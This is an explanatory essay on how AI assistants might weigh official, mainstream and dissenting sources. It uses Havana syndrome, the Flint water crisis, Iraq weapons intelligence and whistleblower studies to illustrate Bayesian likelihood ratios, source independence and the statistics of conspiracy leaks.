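# How AI assistants weigh official, mainstream and dissenting sources, and whether people who distrust institutions can accept the result

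## What it means for an assistant to weigh sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, drawing on text that people wrote. On many questions, those people contradict one another. A government agency may give one account, a newspaper another, and a former employee of the agency may dispute both. To answer, an assistant has to give some accounts more weight than others. A source-weighting policy is any rule that makes it do so, whether a company wrote the rule down or the model learned it in training. People disagree over how far assistants should defer to official bodies and established news organisations, how much the word of an insider or a dissenting scientist should count against those sources, and whether someone who distrusts institutions has any reason to accept the result.

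### One question and its possible answers

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo and severe headaches, and over the following years US officials reported similar episodes in other countries. Did a foreign government attack them?

The US intelligence agencies said in 2023 that foreign responsibility was very unlikely. Of the seven agencies that took part in the assessment, five judged it "highly unlikely", one called it "unlikely" and one took no position (Michigan Public, 2023). An update in January 2025 kept the overall judgment at "very unlikely".

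Investigative reporters reached nearly the opposite view. The CBS News programme 60 Minutes, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Russia-focused outlet The Insider released a joint investigation in 2024. The Insider's 2026 follow-up, *The biggest cover-up of my adult life*, names members of a Russian military intelligence unit as the likely attackers and a directed energy weapon as the likely means. The same year, CBS News cited three sources from different government agencies in *Former CIA officer criticizes the agency's investigation into Havana Syndrome*. The sources said that undercover agents bought a portable microwave weapon from a Russian criminal network in 2024, and that tests on rats and sheep produced injuries like those of the human patients. They did not link that device to any particular case.

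A former CIA officer, whose name CBS News withheld, had worked on the agency's own inquiry and said his superiors seemed to want it to conclude that the causes were psychosomatic, atmospheric or environmental. He resigned in 2022.

Suppose someone asks an assistant what caused Havana syndrome. It could say that US intelligence found a foreign attack very unlikely and mention the reporters in a closing sentence, or it could say that growing evidence points to a Russian weapon and that the CIA resisted this conclusion. Either answer ranks one party above the others. Even "nobody knows" treats the reporters' evidence as too weak to settle the matter, which is roughly what the agencies' analysts thought of it. Setting out both positions at equal length ranks them as equals, which critics call false balance if the evidence favours one of them. Refusing to answer leaves the user with whatever account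 they had heard before.

Deferring to the official position would not have been simple either, because that position changed. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments. A memo from her office said that they had selectively excluded relevant intelligence and suppressed alternative analysis, according to Lillis in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. Withdrawing a finding that an attack was very unlikely does not establish that one took place, and Lillis reports that analysts still disagree strongly about the cause. There are serious reasons to doubt that an attack took place. Officials had explained the vast majority of cases by other causes, and doctors examined some patients long after the symptoms began. William Burns, who ran the CIA under President Biden, took the job expecting the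 evidence to implicate Russia and gradually changed his mind when analysts kept finding nothing definitive.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025) sets out the interim findings of its CIA subcommittee, which thought it "increasingly likely" that a foreign adversary was behind some portion of the cases. So for about a year and a half, two parts of the US government were telling the public roughly opposite things.

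### Kinds of source

An official source is a government body, regulator or intergovernmental agency speaking in its own name. The CIA's published view is an official source, but a CIA employee who talks to a reporter without permission is not. A mainstream source is a large established news organisation, such as CBS News, or a professional or scientific body outside government, such as a national medical association. Investigative journalism is a way of working rather than a type of outlet, in which reporters gather documents and witnesses to establish something that the people responsible have hidden.

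A whistleblower is someone who discloses alleged wrongdoing by their own organisation. A dissenting expert is a person with relevant credentials who rejects the view of most specialists in the field. A conspiracy claim is a claim that a group secretly caused or concealed an event. Such a claim can be true. President Nixon's aides concealed their part in the Watergate burglary, and anyone who said so in 1972 was making a conspiracy claim.

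These categories overlap a good deal. 60 Minutes is a mainstream source, yet much of its Havana reporting depends on unnamed people inside the government. Greg Edgreen, an army officer who ran the Pentagon's investigation, was an official source until he retired. He then told the programme, in *Russian nexus revealed during 60 Minutes Havana Syndrome investigation*, that Russia was attacking US officials and that the government had set the standard of proof impossibly high. David Relman of Stanford University is harder to classify. Relman led two scientific panels at the government's request, and says both found pulsed radiofrequency or microwave energy the most plausible explanation for a subset of cases. The intelligence agencies disagree, but it is much less clear whether most specialists do. Calling Relman a dissenting expert therefore needs further argument, unless the agencies' analysts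 are treated as the relevant specialists.

The label "conspiracy claim" is the least useful here, because it fits both "Russia secretly attacked American officials" and "the CIA covered it up". The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee has called the withdrawn assessments fraudulent and manufactured. A rule to prefer official sources to conspiracy claims would therefore give an assistant no guidance, because official sources make some of those claims.

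An older case, whose outcome is known, shows the same overlap. In June 2015 Miguel Del Toral, an employee of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote an internal memo about lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. According to Bridge Michigan's timeline of the crisis, Curt Guyette broke the story of the memo on 9 July. Guyette was a reporter, but he worked for the Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, rather than a newspaper. Brad Wurfel, the spokesman for the state's environmental agency, responded that anyone concerned about lead in Flint's water "can relax". He also called Del Toral a "rogue employee", according to The World's *The mom and the EPA ‘rogue employee’ who exposed Flint’s water crisis* (2016). Del Toral was a federal official and is popularly described as a whistleblower, although his memo was largely about failures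 in the city's water treatment, not the EPA's own conduct. An assistant told to trust "the government" that July would have had to choose between a federal official and a state agency.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

How an assistant weighs sources depends on several stages, most of them finished long before a user asks a question. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and the statements it most readily produces are those that recur there in many wordings. An agency's press release that hundreds of news sites rewrote therefore has an advantage over a memo that one site posted, whatever the merits of either. In later training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and the company adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. If the raters prefer answers that cite a health agency, the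 model learns to cite health agencies, even though no one wrote that down as a rule. When a question arrives, many assistants also perform retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model, so the search largely determines which accounts the model has available. Finally, a company may use the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user's first message, to tell the model to favour some sources or be wary of others.

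These stages can conflict. For example, if a model's training text ends in the spring of 2026, it will contain the January 2025 assessment as the current view of US intelligence, but nothing about the withdrawal in June. Without retrieval, the assistant would probably present the withdrawn document as the government's position. With retrieval, it might find the news report of the withdrawal. It might equally find an opinion article such as *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), which treats the Pentagon's payments of nearly $3 million to affected staff, and its renaming of the investigating team after "directed energy", as signs of how seriously the government regards the threat. The article's facts may be accurate, but the payments do not show who caused the injuries, and a model that treated them as an official admission would be giving them too much weight.

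### How this differs from a search engine

Search engines have weighed sources for decades, but they show the user a ranked list. A page of search results on Havana syndrome shows the intelligence assessment, The Insider and CBS News as separate items, each with its publisher's name. The reader can see the ranking, though not the reasons for it, and can skip the top item if they distrust it. An assistant replaces the list with a single answer in which it has already filtered the disagreement between sources, and the reader can't tell from the text that a source was left out.

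Links to sources repair some of this if people follow them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. Those figures cover everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly speaking, a little under half of those users say they regularly click through. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they do it to verify the news or to find out about the source. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

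Some users deliberately ask assistants to weigh sources for them. A third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in the news is low.

The difference between assistants and search engines is also shrinking, because search engines now write answers themselves. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. For some news queries, especially those about breaking news, Google shows a row of original articles instead of a summary. This is also a way of weighting sources, but it leaves more of the weighing to the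 reader.

### How many people rely on assistants

Not many people use AI chatbots for news in the narrow sense yet. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Internationally, the Reuters Institute finds that 10% use them for news in a given week, up from 7%, and only 1% call them their main source. Use is higher among the young. It is also higher among people who place themselves on the far left (16%) or the far right (15%), which the institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news.

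But news use is a poor guide to how people use AI for information overall. Someone might ask the Havana question out of curiosity, years after the headlines, and many people would not call that getting news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents to a survey Simon worked on had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024.

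A badly weighted answer could do the most direct harm in health, and more people use AI for health information than for news. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, found that a quarter of adults say they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. Some of them will have symptoms that a health agency and a dissenting doctor explain differently.

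### Legitimacy, and two ways to go wrong

Because the weights affect so many people, it matters what gives anyone the right to set them. This is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses that are easy to confuse. A rule-setter is legitimate in the factual sense if people accept its authority, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept it.

Legitimacy in one sense does not guarantee legitimacy in the other. A Flint resident who believed the state agency in July 2015 accepted an authority that did not deserve it on that question. A company might also adopt a well-founded rule for weighing medical evidence that the institution-sceptical public, meaning people who report little or no trust in government, the press or scientific bodies, rejects outright. Growing use does not show legitimacy in either sense. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% gave fast and easy answers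 as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

Whoever sets the weights can err by trusting official sources too much or too little. Too much trust entrenches official errors. The University of Iowa's *Background on the Flint Water Crisis* reports that Flint's testing methods underestimated lead, which kept the city's overall figures technically within the legal limit. An assistant that deferred to those figures would have told parents that the water was safe. Virginia Tech researchers measured 13,200 parts per billion of lead, against a federal limit of 15, at the home of LeeAnne Walters, whose complaints had started the inquiry (Michigan Public, 2016). A later study found that the share of children under five with elevated lead in their blood had doubled while the city used the new water supply. The error came to light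 because Walters, a federal employee and a few outside researchers would not accept the official answer. It might have lasted longer if an assistant had been giving that answer to every worried parent in the city.

An assistant that trusts official sources too little amplifies false conspiracy claims. If the analysts who doubted a foreign attack were right, an assistant that sided with the reporters and the former CIA officer has falsely told its users that Russia maimed American officials and that the CIA hid it. It has also given sick people a wrong explanation of their illness, which could keep them from looking for the right one. The Flint and Havana cases look similar from the outside because each has an insider, a reporter working from leaked material, and an agency that dismisses them both. A rule that gave insiders more weight relative to agencies would have helped in Flint but, if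 the analysts were right, would have done harm in the Havana case.

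## How much a source's word should count

Rather than prefer agencies or insiders across the board, an assistant can judge each report by its likelihood ratio: the probability that the source would make the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the effect on a belief:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

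Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable. A ratio of 1 means the report should change nothing, because the source would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false. If several sources are independent, their ratios multiply. *The Bayes' factor* (Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2021), a paper on evidence in court, calls the ratio the best measure of what a piece of evidence is worth.

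### A worked example

Suppose someone accuses a water agency of hiding contamination, and an assistant puts the chance that this is true at 2% before hearing any testimony. The agency denies it. A guilty agency would deny it 80% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. An insider then comes forward with documents, and later a second, unconnected source supports the accusation.

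| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.020 | 2% |
| The agency's denial | 0.84 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| An insider with documents | 50 | 0.86 | 46% |
| A second, independent source | 10 | 8.6 | 90% |

The denial barely changes the probability, even though the agency knows more about its water than anyone else. Its weight depends on how the agency behaves when it has something to hide. If inspectors and courts made lying so risky that a guilty agency would deny the charge only 20% of the time, the same denial would have a ratio of 0.21 and lower the probability to 0.4%. So there is a good argument for deferring to official denials only where officials face serious consequences for lying.

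An admission is far stronger evidence than a denial. If a guilty agency would confess one time in twenty and an innocent one would confess one time in a thousand, a confession is 50 times as likely to come from a guilty agency, the same ratio as for the insider.

The insider's ratio of 50 is possible even if insiders are rare. For example, 10% of real cover-ups could produce someone with documents, while only 0.2% of innocent agencies face such a person. If the source were instead an anonymous post with a ratio of 2, the probability would rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and the assistant should still consider the accusation very unlikely.

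### What moves the ratio

A source with no access to the facts would say much the same thing whether or not the claim was true, which moves the ratio towards 1. The same happens when a source has access but is not competent. For example, Flint's flawed testing methods made a reassuring result fairly likely even if the water was dangerous.

An incentive to lie matters because it makes a false report more probable. Suppose the insider at the water agency has just lost a promotion, and this doubles the chance of a false accusation from 0.2% to 0.4%. The ratio falls from 50 to 25 and the probability from 46% to 30%. The grudge weakens the testimony but does not cancel it, so an assistant would be wrong to dismiss the insider because of it.

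The risk of being caught has the opposite effect. Someone who gives a name, swears an oath and could lose a career is less likely to invent a story than someone who posts anonymously. Documents also help, because forging convincing laboratory records takes skill and other people can check them against the originals, so liars seldom supply them. Particular whistleblowers and dissenting experts need closer tests, but even a suspicious-looking fact about a source is relevant only if it changes at least one of the two probabilities.

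Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. The result would be 26% if the insider's ratio were 20 instead of 50, and 63% if it were 100. The calculation still helps because it shows which judgments affect the answer and by how much.

### Ten copies of one source

Suppose ten websites copy the anonymous post. The probability of a cover-up should stay at 3%, but an assistant that counts the copies as ten sources doubles the odds ten times, a factor of 1,024, and arrives at about 95%. It would then be more confident of the cover-up than if it had heard from both the insider and the second source.

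The correct rule for combining two sources is to multiply the first source's ratio by the second's, with the second ratio calculated *given what the first source has already said*. A site that copies the post would publish it whether the story was true or false, so its ratio is 1. Many cases fall between copying and independence. If the second source in the water example were a reporter working from the insider's own documents, who had at least checked that they looked genuine, the ratio might be 1.5 instead of 10. The probability would then be 56% instead of 90%.

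Official statements need the same treatment. If ten newspapers print the agency's denial, it still counts as one denial. An assistant that counted ten would cut the probability that the allegation is true from 2% to under 0.4%, when one denial justifies cutting it only to 1.7%. Because of how language models learn, they could easily make this mistake in favor of either side.

### Shared informants in the Iraq weapons reporting

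The reporting on Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003 shows how hard it can be to see that sources are not independent of each other. The US government said that Iraq had biological weapons, newspapers carried similar stories from their own informants, and foreign intelligence services seemed to agree. A reader who treated these as independent sources would have been almost certain that Iraq had the weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that the prewar assessments of the biological programme were almost entirely wrong.

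Most of the case that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed on his statements but would not let American officers question him. A Pentagon intelligence unit circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

In October 2002 the US agencies published a joint estimate that cited multiple sources for the claim about the laboratories. Besides Curveball there were three, each with one report. One of them later recanted. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Pentagon unit had issued a notice in May 2002 calling this source a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again in July.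 Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same four people when he addressed the United Nations in February 2003.

A hundred reports from Curveball were little stronger as evidence than a few, because someone who invents a laboratory can also invent details about its equipment. Analysts also thought other evidence corroborated his story, but a CIA officer objected in December 2002 that it showed only that he had been to the places he described. An engineer would know a site's layout whether or not anyone made weapons there, so confirming the layout has a likelihood ratio near 1.

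Nobody vetted the man properly, partly because the Pentagon unit saw its job as passing on his reports and left validation to the analysts. The analysts judged whether his account was detailed and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could have met the same test. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used, the analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. In a memo, the CIA likewise took years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq had hidden the laboratories well.

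That reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If finding the laboratories would have made their existence more probable, a thorough search that fails to find them must make it less probable. Professional analysts made this mistake in defence of the official position, and people who treat each official denial as further proof of a cover-up make the same one.

Newspapers' own informants were not independent of the government's either. The New York Times said in an editors' note, *The Times and Iraq* (2004), that many of its flawed articles had relied on a circle of exiles and defectors, and that US officials who wanted to intervene had often "eagerly confirmed" their accounts. An official who had heard the same exiles, or who already wanted a war, would probably have confirmed a story even if it was false, though readers would naturally count the confirmation as a second source.

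The exile group sent Congress a list of its successes, 108 news stories that it said contained its material. McCollam (2004) read them all for *How Chalabi Played the Press*. About a quarter had little to do with the group's aims, but together the rest made almost every claim that later formed the case for war. McCollam counted at least six defectors whom the group had supplied to the press, while the group admitted to three. WNYC Studios' *Chalabi in Charge* describes all 108 reports as citing the same six people. That is probably an oversimplification, given what McCollam found, but there were certainly very few informants compared with the number of stories.

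One of the defectors, Adnan al-Haideri, claimed to have visited at least twenty secret weapons sites. The New York Times reported his claim on its front page in December 2001, with caveats. McCollam recounts that news outlets around the world then repeated the story, mostly without the caveats, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency later called al-Haideri's information worthless.

News coverage could also distort a witness's account. *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (Rockefeller, 2006) presented the Senate committee's findings, and senators then discussed one such case. A single source had told Czech intelligence that Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. Senator Carl Levin quoted a Defense Intelligence Agency paper, according to which the source identified Atta only after the attacks, when news media had already circulated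 his picture widely. By then, someone who had seen a different man could easily have mistaken him for Atta. Vice President Cheney nevertheless said on television that the meeting was "pretty well confirmed".

The exile group was not to blame for the whole failure, though many commentators said it was. *The media's curveball* (2005), a post on the conservative blog Power Line, quotes the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence. The commission found that Curveball had no connection with the group, and that sources linked to the group had "a minimal impact" on the agencies' prewar assessments. Rockefeller put more stress on the group's attempts to mislead Washington with false defectors. The two accounts can both be true, because the group could have tried hard to deceive the government but succeeded mostly with newspapers. Another famous claim, that Iraq had bought aluminium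 tubes for making nuclear fuel, came from US intelligence, not from defectors.

There was independent dissent. Michael Massing writes in The New York Review of Books that intelligence analysts argued bitterly from the summer of 2002 over how officials were using the data, and that many journalists knew about the disputes but few reported them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency challenged the claim about the tubes in January 2003, The New York Times reported the challenge on page A10. An assistant reading that winter's newspapers should have given it more weight than another article about defectors, because the inspectors had their own evidence.

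### Whether conspiracy claims deserve a low starting figure

The result in the water example depends on the 2% prior it started from. With a prior of 0.1%, the denial, the insider and the second source together give about 30%. With a prior of 10%, they give 98%. The right prior depends on which cases are used for comparison. Cover-ups may be rare among water agencies in general, but they're presumably more common among agencies that have just switched to a cheaper supply and are ignoring complaints about the colour of the water.

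Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a claim should be presumed unlikely simply because it alleges a conspiracy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper thought that conspiracies happen but seldom succeed, since few things turn out as people intend. Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that Popper had refuted only the view that conspiracies explain everything, which hardly anyone holds, and that many conspiracies have succeeded.

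In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley accepts that some conspiracy claims are well founded but gives a reason to distrust those that go unproven for years. Believers have to suppose that more and more investigators, journalists and scientists are either lying or fooled, and eventually they distrust so many people that they have little basis for believing anything they have not seen themselves. Quassim Cassam goes further in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019). He separates ordinary accounts of real plots from capitalized Conspiracy Theories, which he considers speculative, amateurish and mainly political propaganda, and he argues that it is reasonable to reject these as a class.

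Those who would judge each claim separately answer that conspiracy theories are not a clearly bounded class. Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that the supposed improbability of conspiracies depends on how one defines "conspiracy" and "conspiracy theory". If the definition covers every group that ever concealed something, conspiracies are common and include cartels and suppressed test results. If it covers only theories that experts have rejected, nearly all of them are false by definition, and we learn nothing about a new one. Hagen, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Failure of Intellectual Critique*, describes case-by-case judgment as the emerging consensus among philosophers, though not among social scientists. But Hagen takes a side in the dispute, and the philosopher Cassam disagrees.

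The case-by-case side is right that the label "conspiracy theory" is a poor guide to how likely a claim is before we examine the evidence, because it covers both a local agency hiding a bad test result and a faked moon landing. Cassam's distinction does not help much with a new accusation either, because we have to examine its evidence before we can tell which kind it is.

General distrust of conspiracy claims still has some merit. They are easy to invent, so most of those made without any evidence will be false, and an assistant cannot investigate every one. That justifies a low prior, but an assistant should still consider an insider's documents when they turn up. The water example, in which the probability rises from 2% to 90%, shows how far a low prior can move. Keeley's argument also still holds, because it depends on how many people would have had to keep the secret and for how long,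 which one can estimate for each claim.

### How fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. In the model, *N* people know a secret, and each has a small probability *p* of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* stays constant, the probability that the secret has come out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

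Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin could have cured them. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes chose assumptions that made leaks look less likely, counting everyone on the staff as knowing the secret (30,000 people at the NSA) and using the lowest of the three leak rates, about four in a million per person per year. The rate from the FBI case was sixty times higher.

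Even on this assumption, large conspiracies fail quickly. A moon-landing hoax known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A vaccine conspiracy involving 22,000 people at the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control would take about 35 years to reach the same chance of exposure. To keep the risk of exposure below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could include no more than 1,257 people.

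Grimes's model gives a strong reason to doubt claims that need a vast number of conspirators. If nobody has leaked, the likelihood ratio of that silence is 1 − L. For the moon hoax after fifty years, it is practically zero. For the 22,000 health officials after ten years, it is 0.42, which would lower a prior of 2% to a little under 1%. The model gives hardly any reason to doubt the water accusation. If twenty people at the water agency know about the contamination, the chance that one of them exposes it within five years is only 2.4%, even at the FBI's leak rate, so their silence is almost no evidence that the agency is innocent.

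The model has drawn heavy criticism. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agrees that big secrets tend to come out, but objects that a basic mathematical error throws off the entire model. The original equations were wrong for cases where conspirators died off over time. They allowed the probability that the secret had *already* come out to rise and then fall, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this and noted that the main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, did not change.

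Another remaining flaw is that the model allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, because φ cannot exceed 1. Its result for a large group therefore depends on the unit. Grimes, counting in years, found that 714,000 drug-company employees could hide a cancer cure for about 3.2 years before the chance of exposure reached 95%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used practically the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and estimated only 45 weeks for 887,000 drug-company employees. Nearly all of the difference comes from the change of unit. The flaw makes the model overestimate how long huge conspiracies can last, so correcting it would strengthen Grimes's conclusion about them.

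The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All three secrets came out, and nobody can include the ones that never did, so the estimate of *p* may be too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his generous assumptions elsewhere outweigh it, and adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come to light quickly. But Watergate also came out, so the example has the same bias. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* (Hagen, 2022) concludes that the common belief that they do has poor support, and that some types of conspiracy probably do not tend to fail.

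The number of people who know is also uncertain. If only 1,000 people at NASA had known about a hoax, the same formula would give an 18% chance of exposure in fifty years. Grimes replies that a scientific fraud could not stay within a small group, because other scientists using the data would notice it. His argument is convincing for climate science, where thousands of people examine the measurements, but much less convincing for a municipal laboratory whose raw results nobody else sees.

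Finally, in the model, leaks are independent and a single leak ends the conspiracy. But insiders who see a colleague punished may keep quiet, and people may ignore a leak. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters about the forensic methods to FBI superiors, who disregarded them. Others had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study in the 1960s, years before Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. In both cases the secret lasted longer because the people who heard about it gave the insider too little weight. An assistant would make the same mistake if it dismissed insiders on the ground that real conspiracies always leak, because conspiracies leak through insiders.

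### When to call a claim likely

A probability does not settle what an assistant should say. That also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the claim is true. If the assistant calls it likely, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does not, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Calling the claim likely has the lower expected cost when

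p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose wrongly accusing the water agency is three times as bad as failing to call a true accusation likely. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

At 3%, with only the denial and the anonymous post to go on, the assistant should say that a cover-up is very unlikely and that the accusation rests on one unsigned post without documents. If the user says they saw the accusation on ten sites, the assistant should explain that all ten copied it from the same place. It should not call the claim disproved unless someone has tested the water.

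Once the insider comes forward and the probability rises to 46%, the assistant should say that the matter is unresolved. It should tell the user what the documents appear to show, that the agency denies it, and which test would settle the question. Giving only the denial would leave out the evidence that raised the probability from 2%, and calling the accusation a conspiracy theory would be worse. The matter would still be unresolved if the insider's ratio were anywhere from 20 to 100, because the probability would stay below 75%.

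At 90%, the assistant should call the cover-up likely, name the two sources and include the denial. It should not call the cover-up proven, because about one in ten such accusations would be false. This verdict is easier to overturn than the one at 46%. If the insider's ratio is really 20 and the second source's is 5, the probability is only 63%, so the assistant should check carefully that the two sources are independent before giving this verdict.

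Health advice needs a different threshold from accusations. If drinking contaminated water is twenty times as bad as buying bottled water for no reason, the threshold for recommending bottled water is 1/21, or about 5%. At 46%, the assistant should tell a parent to use bottled water and get the tap tested, but it should not say that the agency is probably lying. The low threshold justifies only the precaution, and describing a probability of 30% as "likely" would be dishonest regardless of how bad each mistake would be.

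People who agree about all the evidence may still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. An agency employee who could lose a job over a false accusation might want the threshold for saying there was a cover-up set at 75% or higher, while a resident who thinks a missed cover-up is just as bad as a false alarm would set it at 50%. If the probability is 60%, they would want different answers. If the assistant gives a rough probability along with its verdict, each of them can apply their own threshold.

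## Judging whistleblowers, investigative reporters and dissenting experts

The water example assumed that an insider with documents was 50 times as likely to come forward if the agency was guilty as if it was innocent. For a real accuser, an assistant has to estimate that figure from what it can learn about the person and the accusation.

### What makes a whistleblower credible

Whether the whistleblower saw the wrongdoing matters most. A technician who says they ran tests that failed may be lying or mistaken, and someone who repeats the technician's account adds a second chance of error. Documents that record the wrongdoing help much more than documents that show only that a project or a meeting existed. An oath deters lies only about what the witness asserts. Personal sacrifice is good evidence that a whistleblower is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since people also ruin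 their careers over honest mistakes.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010). They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. The company itself did so in 64 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, only 7%.

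So employees came forward first in roughly 26 of the 216 cases, or 12%, which is close to the 10% assumed for real cover-ups in the water example. The true share is probably lower, because the study could not include frauds that never came out. Most of these frauds surfaced without an employee coming forward first, so the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that a company is innocent.

In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. But US law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are most often available, compared with 14% in other industries.

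A reward of that size is a motive to exaggerate. But the law pays only when the government recovers money, so a false report is much less likely to earn anything than a true one. Dyck and colleagues conclude from the healthcare cases that rewards need not lead to too many frivolous suits. An assistant should therefore ask what the money depends on, because a bounty that depends on a successful case weakens testimony less than a book deal that pays the same whether or not the story is true.

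None of this shows how often whistleblowers are right. The largest dataset on that is from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations at least partly correct. The figure was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. If both groups were making similar allegations, a name would roughly double a report's likelihood ratio. Part of the gap is probably due to anonymous reports being harder to investigate. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

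The 44% figure is a poor prior for a public accusation. The largest category in the data is workplace conduct, which includes many complaints about incivility. The calculation also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Investigators generally work for the organisation that the report is about, which may help explain why only 16% of retaliation complaints succeeded, compared with 83% of reports of an imminent threat.

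The SEC does not publish a comparable rate. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards to 48 people. That ratio, roughly one in 500, doesn't measure how many tips are true, because an award requires a successful case with penalties above $1 million and often comes years after the tip. The number of tips is also a poor measure of wrongdoing, since two people sent about 12,000 of them.

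### Theranos and David Grusch

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors valued it at about $9 billion, and its board included two former secretaries of state. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who had joined its laboratory soon after university, saw quality checks fail and took their concerns to regulators. The laboratory's former director, Adam Rosendorff, talked anonymously to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Federal inspectors found that the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos later voided two years of test results from its own machine. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, though it acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

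David Grusch looked more impressive at first. He had been an Air Force intelligence officer and had served on the Pentagon's UFO task force. In July 2023 he testified to Congress, under his own name and under oath, that the United States was hiding a programme to retrieve and copy craft of non-human origin, which the Pentagon denied (Merchant, 2023, *Whistleblower tells Congress the U.S. is concealing 'multi-decade' program that captures UFOs*).

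Cheung and Shultz had worked with the machines, but Grusch said officials had denied him access to the programme. He based his account on interviews with about 40 people over four years. According to Good Morning America, he told the committee he was "speaking to the facts as I have been told them". If his colleagues did tell him about crashed craft, he testified truthfully whether or not the craft exist. His oath therefore adds very little to the evidence that they exist.

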